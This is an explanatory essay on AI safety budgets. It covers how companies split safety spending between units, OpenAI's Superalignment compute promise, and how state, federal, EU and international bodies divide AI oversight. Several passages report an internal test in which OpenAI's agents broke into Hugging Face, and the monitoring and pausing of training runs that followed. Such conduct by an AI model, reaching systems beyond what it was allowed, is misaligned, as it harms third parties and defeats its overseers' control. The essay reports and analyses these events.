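Studying one company wouldn't be enough, because its chatbot unit could be a misleading comparison for its coding unit. The chief executive might take money from the chatbot unit to pay for the coding unit's response to the rival, and both units benefit from work on the base model. Researchers would need many companies, several years of accounts from before and after the rival's arrival, and one definition of safety spending throughout. They would also have to add the newcomer's safety spending to find the effect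 on the industry's total, and record accidents, since the English hospitals show that safety can change when spending doesn't.

Researchers could get part of the answer sooner by randomly assigning people to groups of one, two or five developers and having them divide a budget between safety and speed. Some groups would share a fixed pool, while others would receive new money for each entrant. If safety spending fell only in the groups with a fixed pool, that would support the mechanism in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. The sums would still be small, but unlike the existing experiment, this one would vary the competition and measure a budget.

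## Dividing the budget inside one organisation

Units under one management can spend too little on safety, even though their chief executive could order them to spend more. Each unit's head is responsible for one product, but a serious failure also damages the base model, the brand and the permission to operate that all the units share.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026, much of the burden fell on people who had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each project separately before letting it resume. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to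 $15 million. In November, California sued the whole company over the test and the practices behind it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Why a unit stops too early

In the earlier example, the coding agent causes 80e^(−0.2*s*) million dollars of expected harm a year after its unit has spent *s* million dollars on safety. Suppose the unit bears only 40% of that harm, through refunds and lost customers. The other 60% falls on the chatbot unit and on head office, which pays for lawsuits and repairs to the base model.

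Another dollar of safety spending removes 16e^(−0.2*s*) dollars of harm. The company would want to spend until that falls to $1, at *s* = ln(16)/0.2, or about $13.9 million. The unit gets only 40% of the benefit, 6.4e^(−0.2*s*), so it stops at about $9.3 million. That is $4.6 million less spending, but the remaining harm rises from $5 million to $12.5 million, so the company is $2.9 million a year worse off.

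How companies pay managers can widen the gap. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study employees who divide their attention between tasks, some easier to measure than others. A strong reward for a measurable task draws attention away from the rest. Suppose the coding unit's head gets a bonus of 1% of the unit's profit, and that moving one engineer from testing to new features for a month adds $200,000 of profit and $300,000 of expected harm. The head gains $2,000 and the company loses $100,000 in expectation, but nobody sees the loss unless an accident happens.

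Adding a safety bonus helps only if the company can measure safety. For example, the head could earn a bonus for completed tests by running easy ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's attention. This can explain why some employers pay fixed salaries even when they have good measures of output. Giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people also helps. In an AI company, that would mean having testers whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

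Safety work can also lose out when divisions compete for central funds. The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 1997 that head office can create value by moving money from weaker projects to stronger ones. That favours projects with visible returns, and a safety team's best result is the absence of an accident. In 2000 Stein and David Scharfstein argued that when division managers lobby, head office may placate those running weak divisions with larger investment budgets, which the strong divisions pay for. A safety team with no sales and no powerful advocate would probably do badly under either kind of competition, though neither paper is about safety.

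### Charging the unit for the other 60%

Head office can close the gap by charging the coding unit for the harm it doesn't bear. Each year an internal risk office estimates the remaining harm and deducts 60% of it from the unit's profit. The unit then gains the full 16e^(−0.2*s*) from another dollar of safety spending, so it chooses to spend $13.9 million. Head office needs to estimate the risk but doesn't need to know how to make a coding agent safer.

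The unit's head will object. The charge is only $3 million a year, but the unit's total cost, including its safety spending and its own share of the harm, rises from $14.3 million to $18.9 million. Head office could compensate the unit with a fixed $4.6 million a year and still leave the rest of the company $2.9 million better off. The payment has to be the same whatever the unit does, or it would weaken the incentive.

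The risk estimate needn't be exact. The unit spends $12.1 million if the risk office puts the harm at half its true level, and $16.2 million if it puts it at double. Either mistake costs the company less than $0.5 million a year, compared with $2.9 million for having no charge. But the charge has to fall when the product becomes safer. If it were a percentage of sales, the unit would have no new reason to make the agent safer and would still spend $9.3 million.

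Companies already use internal charges for things they can measure. Microsoft has charged its divisions for carbon emissions since 2012, and it can calculate many of those emissions from fuel and electricity use. The risk from a coding agent is much harder to calculate, and the unit being charged supplies most of the evidence. That unit may find it cheaper to produce reassuring test results than a safer agent. An internal charge therefore suits frequent failures, such as deleted files, which the risk office can check against customers' complaints, but it works poorly for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

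Head office could instead pay 60% of the unit's safety bills. Each dollar of safety work would then cost the unit 40 cents, matching its 40% share of the benefit, and it would again choose $13.9 million. The subsidy would cost head office $8.3 million a year and give the unit a reason to label ordinary product work as safety. Under either scheme, the company still ignores harm to outsiders unless it chooses to count that harm. If outsiders bore as much harm as the company does, the best amount for the company and outsiders together would be $17.3 million.

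### A central team, a minimum or a veto

A central safety team can work on the base model, which each unit would rather leave to the other. A levy of, say, 2% of every unit's revenue gives the team an income that grows with the company, and its testers don't answer to the people whose products they test. But the team is further from the products, and the units may feel they have already paid for safety. If the team spends $5 million on tests that the coding unit would otherwise buy, the unit cuts its spending from $9.3 million to $4.3 million, and the total stays the same. To raise the total to $13.9 million this way, the team would have to pay for everything, so it adds more by doing work that the units wouldn't do at all.

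A minimum safety budget for each unit prevents such cuts, leaves the work with the engineers who know the product, and can be checked by an auditor. But a single minimum rarely suits every product. The chatbot's remaining harm is 20e^(−0.2*s*), so the company would want the chatbot unit to spend $6.9 million. A minimum of $13.9 million for both units is right for the agent but makes the chatbot unit spend twice what it should. That wastes $3.2 million a year, slightly more than the company loses if the chatbot unit has no minimum and bears 40% of its harm. Separate minimums would avoid the waste, but head office would have to know how risky each product is.

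Head office can control the product instead of the budget by vetoing releases. If it refuses to release an agent with more than $5 million of expected harm, the unit has to spend $13.9 million to meet that limit. This leaves the unit only $1.6 million a year worse off than it would be with its preferred choice, so it will comply if it believes head office would use the veto.

Head office may have good reason not to delay an agent that falls short of its safety standard. Suppose a unit spends only $9.3 million on safety and presents a finished agent that would earn $50 million a year. Bringing the agent up to standard would take three months and cost the company about $9 million, after allowing for the harm avoided in the meantime. The extra safety is worth $2.9 million a year, so the delay pays only if the agent then stays on sale for about three years. A unit head who expects head office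 to give way has no reason to spend more beforehand.

A company can stop a nearly finished product, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A veto can also fail because a product reaches customers by another route. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in court that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed.

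Checks during development are easier to enforce, because the company loses less by stopping. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has monitored more of its training runs for dangerous behaviour. If the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who wants to continue, whereas a safety office with an ordinary veto usually has to show that a product is dangerous.

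| Arrangement | Typical failure | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Central team paid for by a levy | Units cut their own safety work, or management diverts the team's money | Unit safety budgets fall as the levy rises; management refuses the team's requests although it has not received its full allocation |
| Minimum for each unit | Units meet the figure with cheap or relabelled work | Every unit spends exactly the minimum; spending jumps just before the year ends |
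| Internal charge for risk | Units improve the risk estimate instead of the product | Estimated risk falls but complaints don't; units write their own estimates |
| Central veto over release | Products arrive too late for anyone to stop them | Management announces release dates before testing ends; exceptions become routine |

Because these methods have different weaknesses, a company may do best by combining them. The company in the example could pay for base-model research through a levy, charge the units for frequent failures, and keep the veto for rare, severe ones.

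### Columbia and Texas City

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that budget cuts had left the shuttle's safety system short of staff, independence and authority. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for funding and couldn't do its own detailed analyses. Its staff could either approve the programme's engineering decisions or argue against colleagues who had more information, and they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

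The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff and that those staff have independent funding. This would protect them from a programme manager who was short of money, but not from cuts to the whole agency. The board also doubted that Congress and the White House had provided enough money to fly the shuttle safely.

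In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after operators overfilled a tower and flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that BP had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. The refinery's central training staff had shrunk from 28 people to eight. Asking every refinery for the same percentage cut, like setting one minimum for every product, ignores differences in danger.

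A low rate of personal injuries also reassured BP's managers. Falls and cuts are easy to count, but their number is little help in predicting whether a tower will overflow. The managers paid attention to the kind of safety they could measure, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

Both investigations worked backwards from a disaster. Many organisations cut budgets without suffering one, so we can't use these cases to estimate how much risk a given cut adds. They are better evidence about how a shortage of money leads to bad decisions.

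### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised safety research 20% of its secured computing power over four years, which amounted to a large central budget. A new Superalignment team would lead the work, and OpenAI expected other teams to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between rounds. Senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

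One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. The table shows the number of chips under each reading, assuming OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and twice as many in each later year. The last row applies the percentage to all of the company's chips, not just those it had secured by July 2023.

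| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% of the original chips every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 20% of all chips every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |

By the fourth year, the most generous reading of the promise provides 32 times as many chips as an even 5%. If most of the computing power was due in the last year, nobody could say before then that the promise had been broken, even though the team was already gone.

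In 2024 five senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked how the company would provide the promised 20% or, if it wouldn't, what percentage safety research was getting. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Chief executive Sam Altman then wrote, in a post quoted by NDTV, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". In its original announcement, OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but only to the alignment of superintelligence. Under Altman's wording, the company could also count filters and product tests that it would have paid for anyway.

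Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Pressure from rivals may explain part of that, and so may internal politics. Most of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. As a result, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

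The promise also failed to keep the staff together. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the team, and by August 2024 Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left the company, including the cofounder John Schulman. A firmer promise would have set a number of chip-hours per quarter, let the team use them without further approval, and required OpenAI to publish how many the team had used.

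### Merging and moving teams

At the start of 2023, Google had two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, that had each built large language models and wanted chips from the same parent company. In April it merged them into Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. The merger ended the race between them and allowed one safety programme to serve a shared family of models. Google was still competing with OpenAI, however, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress in AI.

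Alphabet, Google's parent, began reporting the merged laboratory's costs at group level, outside the results of its product divisions. These costs resemble a central team's budget, but they cover all the laboratory's work, and safety isn't listed separately. In 2024 Google also moved its Responsible AI teams into the laboratory to bring them closer to the people building the models. Alphabet's public accounts don't show whether safety spending rose or fell after either change.

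OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety staff. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024 and offered the members other jobs, according to Campbell's testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026). In July 2026 it combined safety and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

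The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for subjects such as biology and cyberattacks, and no one appears to have lost a job.

Chen's reason has some merit, because a safety researcher who joins a project early can prevent a fault that a separate team might find only just before release. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for a similar move in 2024, but thought critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. The *Columbia* board's findings support the critics, since people who depend on a project's managers may find it harder to delay the project. Combining the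 teams can also make a later cut harder to detect, because safety may no longer have its own budget.

OpenAI hasn't published figures that show whether the July reorganisation changed its safety budget. In August it estimated that its new monitoring, which it attributed to the break-in and to Astra's abilities, adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use while running. This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. The monitoring covers all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If that work takes 30 of every 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds another six. OpenAI also put safety and alignment projects first in line to move to its more secure systems, while many other projects remained paused.

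*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the cost has to come out of an internal budget. If the monitoring comes out of each research team's compute allocation, work that needs 100 chip-hours uses about 120. The team then has a reason to give its models tools only when they need them, but also a reason to argue that its work doesn't need monitoring. It has neither reason if head office covers the monitoring.

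## Dividing tasks and costs between levels of government

A chief executive can move money between units, but a central government usually can't move money between the governments below it. Instead, governments divide the tasks, and whichever government gets a task usually has to pay for it. Economists have studied how to divide responsibility for schools, roads and pollution control since the 1950s, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

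### When local spending works better

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates set out the *decentralisation theorem*. Suppose a service benefits only residents of the jurisdiction that provides it, and costs the same whichever level of government provides it. Letting each jurisdiction choose its own amount is then at least as good as having the central government provide one amount everywhere.

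For example, suppose that without inspections, AI products would cause $80 million of expected harm a year in one state, where hospitals and banks use many AI agents, and $20 million in another state of the same country. As with the company's two products, spending *s* million dollars on inspections reduces the harm to 80e^(−0.2*s*) million dollars in the first state and 20e^(−0.2*s*) million in the second. The first state would choose to spend $13.9 million and the second $6.9 million, and their spending and remaining harm would total $30.8 million. If a central government had to spend the same amount in both states, it would choose $11.5 million for each, and the total would be $33.0 million, which is $2.2 million a year more than when each state chooses for itself.

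That saving can disappear if either of the theorem's conditions fails. If every inspection office needs its own testing laboratory at $3 million a year, a second office adds $3 million, which is more than local choice saves. The saving also shrinks when harm crosses borders. If half the harm from each state's products falls on the other state, each state ignores that half and spends less ($10.4 million and $3.5 million). The total is then $33.9 million, worse than under central provision. In this example, local choice is better only if each state bears at least 55% of the harm from its own products.

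The theorem also assumes that a central government treats every state alike. The government could in principle spend $13.9 million in one state and $6.9 million in the other, but Oates thought it would often lack the local knowledge to do so, or face political pressure against favouring some places.

Oates's remedy for spillovers is a matching grant, which works like head office's subsidy to the coding unit. If the central government pays half of each state's bill, both states choose the best amounts again.

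### Competing for investment

A state may also spend too little because it fears losing investment. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski showed how this can happen in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (1986). In their model, a country has a fixed amount of capital that moves freely between many identical jurisdictions, which tax it to pay for public services.

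Suppose a state raises its tax rate by 5% and 1% of its investment leaves. Its revenue rises by only about 4%, although its residents lose as much income as if the tax had raised the full 5%. The investment goes to other states, so the country hasn't lost it, but the state that raised the tax counts it as a loss. It therefore stops spending when the last dollar of public services is worth

1/(1 − *e*)

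dollars to its residents, where *e* is the percentage of its capital that leaves for each 1% rise in the tax rate. Here *e* is 0.2, so the last dollar has to be worth $1.25. The first state, if it bore all the harm from its own products, would cut its inspection budget from $13.9 million to $12.7 million. If *e* were 0.5, it would cut the budget to $10.4 million. If all the states raised their taxes together, the investment would have nowhere to go, and each would spend the right amount.

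A state can also attract investment by relaxing its rules. In *Economic Competition among Jurisdictions* (1988), Oates and Robert Schwab found that whether competition makes pollution standards too lax depends on how states raise money. In their model, pollution stays within the state that allows it. States that don't tax capital choose efficient standards even while competing for it, but states that do tax it choose standards that are too lax, because every new factory brings in revenue.

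How much of this applies to AI depends on what a developer has to do to escape a tax or rule. A developer can avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere. But New York's RAISE Act covers developers that make their most powerful models available in the state, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers in New York.

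The act also makes large developers share the running costs of a new state oversight office, so New York doesn't have to tax local investment to pay for it. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. Only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue count as large, so $2 million would be at most 0.4% of a developer's annual revenue.

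Competition between jurisdictions can also be useful. Charles Tiebout argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) that people who can move will choose places whose services and taxes suit them, which pushes local governments to provide what residents want. This works when the benefits stay local. Moving to a state with strict inspections may protect a family from a faulty tenant-screening program, but it won't protect them from a dangerous base model.

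States can also learn from one another's experiments. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made that argument in 1932, and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia repeated it in December 2026, calling states "laboratories of democracy" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that politicians may wait for another state to take the risk and then copy what works.

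State AI laws also work poorly as experiments because the same few companies operate in every state. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. A developer that sells in both states has to investigate within 72 hours anyway, so comparing the two states would show little about the effect of the shorter deadline.

### Which level suits which task

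Political scientists call the sharing of authority among several levels *multi-level governance*. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguish two types. In Type I, governments are nested in a few levels, as Bavaria is within Germany and Germany within the European Union, and each level handles many tasks. Type II consists of bodies that each handle one task. Their memberships can overlap, and members can change or close them when the task changes. A group of national institutes that test AI models together is a Type II body.

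When Type I governments share many tasks, it can be unclear which one is responsible. Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021), in *AI Federalism*, note that German politicians can take credit for a policy or shift responsibility for it, because voters can't easily tell which level is in charge. They collected 40 AI policy documents from Germany's 16 states, with at least one for each state. Several were partly meant to attract industry. Bavaria, for example, wanted to make Munich a "world-class AI centre".

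The table applies both kinds of reasoning to four safety tasks.

| Task | Who bears the harm | Who has the expertise | Who can pay | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | People wherever the model is used, and sometimes everyone | Developers and a few national institutes | National governments, or developers through fees | National, with shared results |
| Enforcing rules on deployed systems | Mostly local users and bystanders | Regulators of hospitals, banks, schools and housing | States and national governments | State or national, above a common minimum |
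| Responding to incidents | The place where the incident starts, then anywhere it spreads | Developers, national cyber agencies and local emergency services | Each level, for its own part | One report to a national body, with action at every level |
| Funding research | Everyone, if the research isn't done | Universities, companies and institutes | Governments with a large tax base | National, or several countries together |

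Evaluating *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given time, fails both of Oates's conditions, because the harm these models can do crosses borders and the fixed costs of evaluation are high. If all fifty American states tested the same model for its ability to help make biological weapons, they would pay for much the same work fifty times, and each would need staff with access to secret information about weapons. The case for some independent duplication justifies only a handful of evaluators.

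Local regulators are better suited to enforcing rules on deployed systems. Whether a hospital uses an AI agent safely depends on its staff, its records and the local law, which a hospital regulator already knows. Fiefia proposed a similar division, in which states would handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

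Responsibility for handling AI incidents is hard to assign to one level of government because no level has all the information. If a coding agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital notices first, but only the developer can quickly check whether the same fault is affecting other customers. A national office can warn other countries. The states shouldn't have to pay for fifty separate reporting systems, but each state needs someone who can act on a warning.

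States have less reason to fund research than any other task. In the earlier example of a disaster that would cost $10,000 billion, a state that bore 3% of the loss would spend at most about $8 billion, and nothing once others had spent that much. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, provides for planning a public computing cluster whose aims include supporting safe AI, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

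### The European Union's division

In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, AI systems made by the developer of their underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee other systems, except those used by EU institutions, which have their own supervisor. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

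The company in the example would therefore answer to the AI Office for its base model, its chatbot and its coding agent. A bank that built its own adviser on the base model would answer to a national authority. If the adviser gave harmful answers because of a flaw in the base model, the national authority could act against the bank, but it would need the AI Office to deal with the model's developer.

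Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the EU's AI Act with its data-protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Critics say some of those authorities have too few resources and apply the law inconsistently. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself fines the developers of general-purpose models, so a developer can't escape a strict regulator by moving to another member state.

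The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and more than 30 companies about copyright and the content they had used for training. Having the EU send one set of questions costs everyone less than having 27 member states each send their own.

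The AI Office has 71 staff in its two enforcement units and is still recruiting, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), but the member states appear to be further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This is only a rough sign of spending, since a country could be paying inspectors without having sent that notice. National parliaments control the money for the work that EU law assigns to member states.

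The EU has since given member states more time by postponing its rules for high-risk systems, most of which national authorities will enforce. The rules now take effect in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### State laws in the United States

Three American states have moved ahead of the federal government by passing similar laws for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The details for Illinois come from *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (National Law Review, 2026).

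| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
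| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Developers pay fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three laws require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. A developer might therefore have to report one serious incident to three states separately, and each state would pay someone to read much the same information.

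California and New York have provided a way to leave the paperwork of reporting to the federal government while keeping their power to punish violations. If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as theirs, each state can let developers follow those instead. A developer that then broke the federal rules would still be violating state law. New York would also require copies of the reports.

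Under SB 53's reporting rules, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so the break-in may not have qualified. California's attorney general investigated it anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). State lawyers can use older, more general laws when a new AI law has a gap.

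California added to its system again in September 2026, passing two laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that the laws don't require developers to be audited. In November the state published proposals for stronger safety legislation. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes them as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

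### Whether federal law should override them

*Preemption* means that a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband grants. This is nearly the reverse of Oates's remedy for spillovers, because states lose federal money for regulating instead of gaining it.

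In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to go further and bar states from regulating how companies develop AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children. Tasks such as requiring safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, would then fall to the federal government or go undone.

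A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required outside audits of large developers every six months and given the federal testing centre $300 million over those three years, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, ten times the centre's current budget, so the draft could have raised total public spending on safety while removing the states' part in it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption.

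The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower. As introduced, it barred new state obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. A new federal official would receive the reports, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

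On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. Her Republican co-sponsor hasn't accepted the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January. As of early December, no federal statute overrides the three state laws.

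The example of the two states with inspection budgets shows why the choice between a floor and a single national level matters. As before, half the harm from each state's products falls on the other state.

| Arrangement | First state spends ($ million) | Second state spends ($ million) | Harm left ($ million) | Spending plus harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States decide alone | 10.4 | 3.5 | 20 | 33.9 |
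| Best single national level | 11.5 | 11.5 | 10 | 33.0 |
| National minimum of 6.9, states may exceed it | 10.4 | 6.9 | 15 | 32.3 |
| National level of 6.9, states may not exceed it | 6.9 | 6.9 | 25 | 38.9 |

The minimum corrects the second state's neglect while letting the first do more. The worst of the four is a national level that is too low and that no state may exceed, because it stops the state facing the most danger from dealing with that danger.

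Industry's main reply is that rules that differ between states are expensive to follow. In the example, the minimum is only $0.7 million better than the best single level, so a single level would be better if the differences cost companies more than that. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel at which Fiefia spoke that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state.

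The chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025, while the laws discussed here apply to the few developers of the largest models and spare small companies the heaviest duties. The cost of a patchwork of these laws is probably modest, especially if states copy one another's definitions and accept a common report.

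Federal pressure can change state policy even without preemption. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, and the bill then failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A state that expects to lose a lawsuit or a grant has less reason to hire inspectors.

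### The network of national institutes

No government can preempt another country's laws, so countries that want to divide safety work must do so voluntarily. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator.

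The members divide some of their testing by subject. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led on cyberattacks. An earlier exercise tested models in ten languages. It makes sense to spread language testing among countries because testing in Swahili or Korean needs native speakers. There is much less reason for ten countries to run the same costly cybersecurity test.

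The network can't make developers hand over their models or make members do their share. It also works less well now that the American centre no longer publishes its assessments, because the other members have to repeat the tests or do without the results.

### Whether regulators race to the bottom

Jurisdictions that fear losing investment may each relax their rules because their rivals have, until all have weaker rules than they would like. Researchers have looked for such a *race to the bottom* in American pollution control, where federal law sets minimum standards and states do much of the enforcement.

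In *Clean Air Federalism* (2001), Matthew Potoski compared states' air-pollution programmes with the federal minimum. Many states exceeded it, and he found little sign that economic competition was holding their standards down. But because the system he studied had a federal minimum, his results don't show what states would have done without one.

*Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States* (Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, 2002) uses figures from 1977 to 1994 on what companies in each state spent on reducing pollution, adjusted for the state's mix of industries. It finds that states became stricter when an already strict neighbour tightened its rules further, but changes in lax neighbours had little effect. This pattern looks more like a race to the top than a race to the bottom.

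A state can also keep strict rules and stop enforcing them. David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. If states were racing to the bottom, each would respond when its economic competitors enforced less than it did, but not when they enforced more. Konisky found that states followed their competitors in both directions. Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006), however, found the one-sided pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules.

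The early AI laws also show that following a neighbour can lead a state to tighten its rules or soften them. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's law and shortened the reporting deadline. But the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the governor insisted on softening it to bring it closer to California's law.

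Bank supervision provides stronger evidence on enforcement because federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks don't choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often.

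Banks held more capital and reported more of their bad loans under federal supervisors than under state ones. More banks failed in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Agarwal and co-authors attribute the leniency mainly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at banks.

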